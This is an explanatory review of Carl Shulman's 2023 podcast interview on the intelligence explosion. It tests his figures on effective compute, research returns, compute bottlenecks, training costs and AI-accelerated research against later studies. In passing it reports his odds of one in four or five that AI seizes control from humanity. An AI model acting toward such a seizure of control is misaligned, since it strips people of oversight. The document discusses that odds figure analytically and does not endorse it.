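# Carl Shulman's June 2023 interview on the intelligence explosion, and how its claims have held up

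## What feedback loop did Shulman describe, and do his numbers make it explosive?

Carl Shulman researches how advanced AI could develop and how it would affect the economy and human control. In 2023 he advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He had given only one podcast interview before Dwarkesh Patel recorded eight hours with him. Patel released the first part, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 14 June 2023.

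The interview is mainly about the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does AI research and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Shulman tried to put numbers on it. He also argued that the fast growth of spending on AI made it fairly likely within about ten years, and cited the evolution of primate brains as support. He estimated how quickly robots and factories could then multiply, and gave odds of one in four or one in five that AI would seize control from humanity.

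Each checkable claim below gets one of four scores: borne out, partly borne out, not borne out, or open, meaning that its date has not arrived or its condition has not been met. Much of the interview concerns AI that does not exist yet, and those parts are not scored but judged on their reasoning.

### How computing power turns into labour

Developers train an AI model by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, a little at a time, until its output improves. The arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. More arithmetic generally produces a better model, and a better training method produces an equally good model with less arithmetic. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

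Effective compute grows when companies spend more on chips, engineers get more calculation out of each dollar of chip, or AI researchers improve the software. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that training budgets were doubling in about six months, hardware efficiency in about two years and software efficiency in less than one year (elsewhere in the conversation he said eight months). These gains multiply, so with the eight-month figure, effective compute grows about sixteenfold a year.

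People do nearly all the work of increasing effective compute. Shulman counted low tens of thousands designing GPUs at NVIDIA, more than 70,000 at the chip manufacturer TSMC, and thousands or tens of thousands in AI research. The feedback loop begins when AI can take over their jobs. A company with twice as many GPUs can then run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, and their work produces more effective compute. Patel asked whether a million copies of one mind are worth a million researchers. Shulman answered that counting copies gives a lower bound, because a company could also train larger, more capable models for the hard problems and leave the easy ones to many small models.

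Shulman expected software to improve faster than hardware. A software improvement can run immediately on every GPU a company already owns, while a new chip design takes months to reach the first chips and doesn't improve existing ones.

In Shulman's account, the loop can also start before AI matches people at everything, provided AI helps researchers enough. A fax machine that raises office productivity by 0.1 percent doesn't start it, but an AI that doubles the research staff's output cuts the doubling time for software from eight months to four, and the AI developed in those four months gives a bigger boost than the one before it.

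### The hardware example

Diminishing returns could still stop the feedback loop. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and each further one takes more work. Shulman measured how much more with what he called input-output curves, which relate research effort to the technical improvement it produces. He had done an early version ten years before with data from Intel and other chipmakers. For the interview he used "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

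Over the period he took from that paper, the computing available per dollar rose a millionfold, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. A millionfold is about 20 doublings and 18-fold is about 4.2, so each doubling of effort yielded almost five doublings of computing per dollar. Shulman pointed out that if the millionfold gain in computing had gone into running AI engineers, the supply of labour would have grown a millionfold, when only an 18-fold increase was needed. Many readers find the 18-fold rise discouraging because it means that progress keeps requiring more effort.

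The arithmetic is right, but the input is wider than "researchers". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom's team measured research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Extra labour alone would have produced less progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite similar hardware figures, about seven doublings per doubling of cumulative research spending historically and about five for GPUs between 2006 and 2022. They think both figures are somewhat high, because factories also improved through practice and scale. Even a large downward correction would leave hardware well above one doubling per doubling, though Shulman did not expect the explosion to begin with hardware.

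### The software example

His evidence for software was thinner. He cited Tamay Besiroglu's "Are models getting harder to find?", which applies Bloom's method to machine learning and estimates research effort from things like papers, citations and employment. As Shulman recalled it, the number of people driving software advances doubled over several years, while the effective compute gained from better algorithms doubled in less than a year.

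Later in the interview, Shulman said that each doubling of software takes perhaps 25 to 35 percent more effort than the last. This figure can be converted into the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Most of the later debate is about r. If each software doubling takes 1.35 times as much effort as the last, r is log 2 / log 1.35, or about 2.3. At 1.25 times, r is about 3.1.

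If AI does all the research, doubling the software also doubles the workforce. Each doubling then needs about 1.3 times as much work as the one before but has twice as many workers, so it takes 0.65 times as long. If the first doubling takes Shulman's eight months, the second takes 5.2 months, the third 3.4, and the tenth about five days. The infinite series adds up to 8 / (1 − 0.65), or about 23 months. With a human workforce of fixed size, each doubling would take 1.3 times as long as the one before, and the first ten would take 28 years. Shulman's numbers therefore make the loop explosive by a comfortable margin.

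An infinite number of doublings in 23 months is impossible, and Shulman expected the gains to run out as software neared the best that the hardware allows. By then, he thought, the systems would be "wildly super intelligent". The sum also requires full automation from the first day, because any step that only people can do would hold back the rest. Patel objected that if a lab's progress depends on a handful of exceptional scientists, automating everyone else may achieve little. Shulman granted that there was a lot of truth in this, and said that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the gain arrives only near the end, with full automation. Labour is the only input in the sum, which leaves out computing power for experiments.

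The starting doubling time of eight months, however, is probably too long. Shulman thought partial automation would already have cut it to four months, or two, by the time AI could do all the research. The workforce would also jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. That would match the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if a researcher's day of work takes half a million tokens and expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's.

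Shulman's figures resemble those in a takeoff model that Tom Davidson published at Open Philanthropy in 2023, in which users choose their own values for inputs such as the pace of software progress and the return to extra research. The resemblance is only weak confirmation, because the model grew out of Shulman's earlier work and he advised on it.

### What later estimates of r make of the loop

Later researchers mostly use an equation from the economics of innovation. Software quality A improves at the rate A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. The returns r are λ/β. Once AI does all the research, E grows in step with A, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as software improves if r is above 1, but if r is below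 1, it falls even as the number of AI researchers grows.

The table compares Shulman's figure with estimates from real data. The last two columns show the results of applying the previous section's arithmetic to each central value, again assuming the first doubling takes eight months.

| Estimate | r (range) | Extra effort for each new doubling | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, software | 2.3–3.1 | 25–35% | 21–25 months |
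| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 44% | 29 months |
| Eth and Davidson, image recognition | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 64% | 45 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 73% | 5 years |
| Tadepalli, cost of running models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 91% | 15 years |
| Epoch AI, computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 131% | progress slows |

The chess figure comes from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which used chess partly because good long-run data on software progress are rare. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) say that the data and models behind these estimates, including their own, are flawed, and that experts disagree because there is little strong evidence to settle the question. Of the five ranges estimated from data, only the one for language models lies entirely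 above 1.

Still, most of the central values are above 1, as Shulman's argument needs, and most are well below the 2.3 to 3.1 that his figures imply. They partly support his claim about returns. The difference is large in practice, because with an r of 1.07 the acceleration would be hard to notice over the first few years.

Most of the drop comes from a higher estimate of how fast the research workforce is growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI models doubles about every nine months, close to Shulman's eight. A widely used estimate that training efficiency triples each year also supports Shulman's figure. But where Shulman had the number of researchers doubling over several years, Tadepalli uses staff numbers at the leading companies since late 2022, which have doubled in under ten months. If it took that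 much hiring to keep software efficiency doubling every eight or nine months, each doubling of research effort yields about one doubling of efficiency.

That reading may be too harsh, because company headcounts include sales and operations staff. The method also assumes steady hiring over a long period, whereas in a sudden burst of hiring, total effort to date grows more slowly than headcount. Other errors run in the opposite direction. Computing power grew quickly in the same years, so some of the progress that seems to come from research labour may have come from more chips. Shulman himself said that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that the result then counts as software progress.

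Chan and colleagues use a middle value for r, the average across three fields in Ho and Whitfill's data, and get a much faster result than the table would suggest. Each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. One reason is that they start from a 4.5-month doubling. The other is that their fitted λ is 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume it less than doubles the pace, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes closer to two years.

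Tadepalli also criticizes the standard model's assumption that researchers can simply be added up, so that enough first-year students equal one brilliant scientist. His own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, his central estimate is 3.45 for widening the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, the figure in the table. Both improved fast enough in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated draws. He warns against reading that as a probability, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training.

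Full automation has not arrived, so the loop is not yet at full strength. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the process to sustain itself. It estimates that reported speed-ups at AI companies imply a current figure of about 9 percent, which is rising.

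### The compute bottleneck

Researchers need GPUs to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If a thousand times as many AI researchers have to share the same chips, most of them will be waiting to use them. Shulman acknowledged in general terms that any other input the work needs would eventually become a bottleneck, but he did not include this in his numbers.

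In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better, and an explosion again depends only on whether r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, even an unlimited number of researchers can produce only a limited amount of research with a fixed supply of chips. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as knowledge grows, fast enough that a fixed team of humans could set one off unaided. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

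They estimated how strongly OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people towards chips between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to salaries. Measured in raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means people and computing are good substitutes. They then measured the research input as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

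I would not lean on either number: → 

 the data come to 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, which fixes the number of large experiments by construction. What their paper does show is how much hangs on the choice between the two measures.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can work at small scale and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. Some kinds of improvement, such as better prompting or better tools around a model, need little computing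 power.

The first two replies are weaker than they look if experiments have to grow with the largest models. An algorithm that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets a company train a model that is effectively twice as large on the same chips, and an experiment at that scale takes as much compute as before. Extrapolating from experiments a thousandth of the size lets a company run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-time gain. The extrapolation would have to keep getting better as models grow to remove the bottleneck.

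Whether Shulman's loop leads to an explosion depends on whether the computing power needed for an informative experiment grows along with the best models. If small experiments stay informative, the loop needs only an r above 1, and most estimates put r just above that. If they do not, automating research on a fixed stock of chips produces a burst of progress and then a slowdown, even if r is 3. To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from 1 to 4 to between 0.5 and 2, and they put the chance of an explosion from software alone at 30 to 60 percent. An explosion is a little easier in Shulman's own scenario, because he expected AI to later improve the chips and make more of them.

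Training time is a lesser obstacle. A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how short each cycle can be, but companies can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten the runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. Davidson estimates that retraining would lengthen the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI by a factor of one to three.

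Better evidence on experiments would have to come from the companies, which know how their research budgets divide between salaries, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI researchers.

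## Why did he expect this within about ten years, and has computing power grown as he said?

The feedback loop requires AI that can do a large share of AI research, and no such AI existed in June 2023. Shulman had two reasons to expect it fairly soon. Evolution seemed to have produced human intelligence largely by enlarging the primate brain and giving it longer to learn, so developers might be able to build such AI by enlarging their models and training them longer. Developers were also adding computing power so quickly that, within ten more years, they would have tried much of the range of amounts that might be enough to build it.

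### Evidence from primate brains

In the 2000s, before neural networks came to dominate AI, Shulman already took the brain as proof that comparable AI was possible. He reasoned that evolution found the brain by brute-force search, so a search on that scale by people should find something similar. But evolution may have been lucky. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so its appearance on Earth doesn't show that it was likely. Shulman, who wrote a paper on this problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he thought it mattered little. He argued that octopuses became quite sophisticated on a separate evolutionary path, and that if the lucky step was the first cell or the first brain, AI developers can skip it.

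Patel drew the opposite lesson from octopuses, suggesting that there might be a hard step between them and humans because they stopped well short of human intelligence. Shulman answered with the work of Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who dissolves brains and counts the cell nuclei to find how many neurons each species has. She found regular patterns in how brains change with size, and described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans also have a longer childhood. Shulman compared the larger brain to a bigger AI model and the longer childhood to a longer training run.

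Other animals did not take the same route, he argued, because most of them die too young. If half of a population of small mammals dies every three months, half survive a three-month childhood, but only 1 in 1,024 survives the ten such periods in a 30-month childhood. Learning for ten times as long therefore cuts an animal's chance of living to use what it learned by a factor of 512, whereas an AI developer who trains a model for ten times as long pays roughly ten times as much. Humans avoided this problem because they are large and long-lived, and because language and technology gave them far more to learn from each other.

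Shulman also said that a human-sized brain would "optimally" train for many millions of years. He was applying the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in 2022 and which relates the best size of a language model to the amount of text it trains on, at about 20 tokens for each adjustable number in the model. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses counts as one such number, the brain needs 2,000 trillion tokens. A person who takes in 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day gets about 90 million tokens a year, and would need more than 20 million years to reach that total.

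The claim holds on those assumptions, but changing them gives very different answers. Counting the brain's 86 billion neurons instead of its synapses cuts the time to under 20,000 years. Counting what the eyes take in, at a guess of a thousand tokens a second, makes it about 100,000 years. The rule also describes one kind of language model, and brains may not follow it. Shulman's argument depends only on the weaker conclusion that a childhood is very short by these standards, which every version of the calculation supports.

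The main objection is that brain size may matter less than how the brain is organised or the culture a person grows up in. Some whales have bigger brains than people but have not developed technology. Shulman replied that whales lack hands, so a large brain has fewer ways to be useful enough to justify the energy it uses. He also didn't think size was the only factor among humans. He estimated from brain-scan studies that doubling the size of a human brain would raise cognitive ability by about two standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average person and the top 2 or 3 percent, while raising the brain's share of the body's energy use from 20 to 40 percent. Even that estimate assumes that the modest correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is causal and holds far outside the range anyone has measured.

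Shulman's account already included culture. Other primates discover tricks, such as fishing for termites with a stick, but they rarely teach them and easily lose them. Shulman cited the economist Michael Kremer, who compared societies that had lived apart for thousands of years and found faster technological progress where more people were in contact. Tasmania, which had one of the smallest populations, even lost some of its fishing techniques. In Shulman's account, humans began gaining techniques faster than they lost them, the techniques fed more people, and bigger brains became a net advantage. He thought this long acceleration was the closest precedent for the intelligence explosion.

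The cultural objection only modestly weakens his case, because language models train on the written record and so start with much of human culture. It is stronger against AI that has to go beyond that record. The objection about organisation is harder to answer. Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that the primate brain's design kept working as the brain grew, but they can't show that today's neural networks have a design that does the same. On this point Shulman relied on the history of AI, in which larger models had repeatedly overcome several weaknesses that critics had called fundamental, including the tendency of a network to forget old skills when it learns new ones.

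### An even spread over orders of magnitude

Biology doesn't settle how much computing power human-level AI would take. At the low end, Shulman doubted that anyone could build it with less computing than a fruit fly's brain does in a minute, which was about what the first AI researchers had. At the high end, enough computing to rerun evolution should be sufficient. Developers could also manage with far less computing than evolution used, because they can select for intelligence alone and because modern training adjusts the whole network towards a better answer instead of waiting for a helpful mutation to arise by chance. Between these limits, he had no strong reason to favour one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) over another, so he gave each about the same probability.

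With an even spread, the chance of success in a given year depends on how much of the range developers cross that year. Shulman cited a study by the research group Epoch AI that covered more than 20 orders of magnitude of growth in training compute since 1952. A little over half of that growth came before 2010, and growth since then had been about four times as fast. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

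GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If training compute starts at 10^25 operations and grows 4.5-fold a year, it rises by 6.5 orders of magnitude in ten years. That covers 65 percent of the remaining range if the range ends at 10^35 operations, and 43 percent if it ends at 10^40. At the pre-2010 pace of about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, ten years of growth would cover only 20 or 13 percent.

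Those percentages are illustrative, because Shulman gave no exact probability or date. He said the scale-up would cover something like half the remaining distance in "the next 10 years or so", so he had to put a lot of his belief on that period. When Patel suggested that a $100 billion training run might produce AI that helps significantly with AI research, Shulman called that the earlier end of what he expected but would not rule it out.

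The result depends heavily on where the range ends, and Shulman gave no figure for how much computing power rerunning evolution would take. It also depends on whether better algorithms count as progress through the range. If they do, and training efficiency keeps tripling every year, a decade of those gains would add another 4.8 orders of magnitude, enough with the extra hardware to pass 10^35. But someone who thinks AI still lacks an essential idea would put most of the probability near the top of the range, where a brute-force search could find the idea by itself, so ten years of fast growth at the bottom of the range would mean little to them.

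### What one training run costs

Patel put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million or $100 million and asked how anyone could keep multiplying it. Shulman answered that each step has to bring enough improvement in performance and revenue to justify the next. He said that a run costing $1 billion was "absolutely going to happen", since the big technology companies had research budgets of tens of billions of dollars. He thought costs could then rise to $10 billion and $100 billion if results kept improving.

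No known training run has cost $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, counting energy and the share of the hardware's life that the run uses up. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The database covers only some models, and a company may have spent $1 billion on a run without disclosing it. Shulman set no deadline, so this claim and the two larger steps remain open.

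Companies could afford such a run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. If the owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, using the whole site for three months costs about $2.1 billion. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is close to a gigawatt.

Total spending is far larger than the cost of any single training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Axios, in *AI's compute wars* (2026), put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. But that money also pays for serving customers,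 running experiments and building sites that will open years later.

Like OpenAI, the much smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax spend only a small part of their research computing on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies testing many training recipes before they commit to a long run. It also gives a reason for caution about size, because Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

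The computing power used in the largest known training runs has followed the same course. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, released in February 2025. That is a 22-fold increase in just under two years, or fivefold a year, slightly faster than the pace in Shulman's argument. The known record has barely grown since then. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. Steady growth of 4.5-fold a year from GPT-4 would have produced a run about six times larger by then. Developers now disclose too little to estimate the computing power used for many leading models, so the true record may be higher.

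### Chip supply and doubling times

Shulman thought the chip industry could support much larger training runs without new factories. He put NVIDIA's revenue at $25 billion and TSMC's at over $50 billion, and said that in 2021 NVIDIA had accounted for less than 10 percent of TSMC's sales, most of which was not for AI. Existing factories could therefore make more than ten times as many AI chips if they made less of everything else.

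The two companies' annual reports suggest that TSMC redirected production to NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA's revenue rose almost fivefold, from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion in the year to January 2025, while TSMC's rose by about a fifth, from $76 billion in 2022 to $90 billion in 2024. Higher profit margins at NVIDIA explain only part of the gap.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Together, those rates give a 37-fold increase over the three years to the end of 2025. Better chips account for perhaps a factor of three, so purchases rose more than tenfold. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) on chips.

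Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gave a higher growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it counted all the AI chips in use, not just the new ones. By January 2026 the total exceeded the equivalent of 15 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Growth in sales may have slowed further during 2026, but Epoch AI cautions that the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

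Shulman's two-year doubling time for hardware was about right. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. As noted earlier, his figure for software also agrees with later estimates.

Shulman appears to have confused training budgets with training compute when he cited Epoch AI as finding that budgets double about every six months. That figure matches Epoch's estimate for compute, which grows 4.4-fold a year and so doubles every 5.6 months. Compute grows partly because chips improve, so using this rate for budgets and then adding hardware gains counts those gains twice. Without the double counting, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year rather than sixteenfold, a difference that hardly affects his argument.

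Epoch AI now estimates that budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, doubling every 6.6 months. Poleg's record has risen more slowly, tenfold since GPT-4, or about one doubling a year.

| Shulman's claim | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 billion training run will happen | Open | Open |
| Runs could go on to $10 billion and $100 billion | Open | Open |
| Existing factories could make over ten times as many AI chips | Borne out | Borne out |
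| Chip performance per dollar doubles in about two years | Borne out | Borne out |
| Training budgets double in about six months | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
| Software efficiency doubles in less than a year | Borne out | Borne out |

### If the scale-up ends without success

Shulman put much of his probability on the ten-year window because he thought the scale-up could happen only once. Companies can move money from other uses into AI, and physicists can move into AI research, but eventually little money and few people are left to move. After that, resources grow only as fast as the economy and the population. At 2 percent a year, a budget takes 116 years to rise tenfold. Better chips and software would still help, but he expected progress to slow if those improvements had also begun to stall.

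Some limits on this growth are already visible. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, after which extending them further probably won't be worthwhile. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than the world's total supply of AI computing because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects further gains in share to become harder within a few years, and notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. That is about 1 percent of the $100 trillion world economy Shulman had in mind. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on construction and equipment by the end of 2026 than their businesses bring in, though an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on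 the leading developers.

A single training run has more room to grow than the industry does, because the most expensive known run used less than a thousandth of the industry's yearly spending. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year from 10^25 operations in 2023, they would reach about 3 × 10^31 in 2033. A run of that size would cost roughly $1 trillion, if Grok 4 cost around $400 million and chips keep improving at their recent rate. The $100 billion run that Shulman defended at length would reach about 3 × 10^30, which is 5.5 orders of magnitude above the 2023 level instead of 6.5. That covers 55 percent of the orders of magnitude between 10^25 and 10^35, or 37 percent of those between 10^25 and 10^40.

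## Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

In Shulman's feedback loop, more computing power speeds up AI research only if the AI it produces helps researchers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said to watch for the point at which AI contributes about as much to research as people do, raising their effective productivity by 50 or 100 percent. A 100 percent increase would cut the software doubling time from eight months to four, and the next round of AI might then add 200 percent.

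AI could start an intelligence explosion while it still had many weaknesses. Shulman thought AI would match people at everything only very late in the process, because chip factories already made tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. If each could do the work of 40 people, the research workforce would jump from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, so the explosion would have to start with weaker AI.

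In June 2023 AI was far below the threshold. Researchers at leading labs told Shulman that it helped little with the core work they knew best, but saved them time when they had to write code outside their specialty. Patel thought progress depended on five or ten people like Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and doubted that this kind of help would ever speed up research much. Shulman expected AI to do work that no lab would hire people for, such as writing a billion programming exercises, and thought a lab could gain a lot from doing a few things in enormous quantity.

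### Which abilities came first

Shulman expected computer science to suit AI because a computer can check the work immediately, by running tests on code or checking whether a proof is valid. He also mentioned forecasts about the mathematics and informatics olympiads, and said it was not obvious that creative problem-solving would be a weak area for AI.

He was right about both. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and a few weeks later an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level at the informatics olympiad. In the fall of 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute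 offered $1 million each. Patel also points to hundreds of other important AI results on questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to answer.

Patel thinks AI does best at the parts of mathematics where answers are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples. These problems are already stated precisely, and Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields.

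Shulman also predicted two ways for AI to make up for its weaknesses. The first was cheap repetition, in which a model tries a problem thousands of times and keeps the best answer or takes a majority vote. This works well when something reliable can pick out the right answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes very large gains on software jobs of this kind. Repetition works less well when the check is poor. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automated tests.

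The second was training on tasks that the AI makes for itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this at the 2024 mathematical olympiad, where it generated variations of a hard problem and trained on them until it could solve the original. Synthetic data has also become one of the main sources of better training text, according to a study that Patel describes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). But Patel says machine-learning researchers still do much of the design of this data, whereas Shulman imagined an AI that could tell which skill it lacked and build its own course of study.

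### From a slowdown to a speed-up

Good results on problems with known answers don't show that AI helps researchers get more done. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up software developers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

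So two years after the interview, AI still didn't help experts with the work they knew best. The trial covered only 16 people, none of whom did AI research in it, and it didn't test later models. The more lasting lesson is that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. For the same reason, company surveys that ask staff how much faster they work deserve little weight. In a review of one such survey at Anthropic, METR (2026) also objected to the small sample and how the questions were framed.

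Estimates for AI companies rose quickly after that. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and soon afterwards at 1.6 times for OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. That overstates the gain in research, because people write more code when it takes less effort, and much of the extra code is less valuable. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the figure still implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers got done.

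### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers.

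METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

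Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the true speed-up depends on how that error changed over time, which is hard to determine from the published scores.

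METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same figures. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of early signs that it soon might.

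Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, among other things, and both bear directly on Shulman's argument. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. The public therefore has a careful outside judgement and one usable measurement, which is more fairly summarized by the range from 1.1 to 2.9 than by 1.9 alone.

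### Three different speed-ups

"Twice as fast" here refers to the models' capability, but Shulman's threshold is for the software behind them, so the figures need converting. Cotra (2026) does most of the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Capability depends on effective compute, which grows through better software and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the acceleration. If software used to account for half of the growth in effective compute, it must now contribute three times as much to double the overall growth rate. If it used to account for two-thirds, it must contribute two and a half times as much. That gives Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are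 both uncertain.

Research uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, has to be even larger than the speedup in software progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computing power matter equally and software progress rises with the square root of labour, so speeding up software progress two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring has not accelerated to make up for this, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that holding it for several months would take an uplift of perhaps 10.

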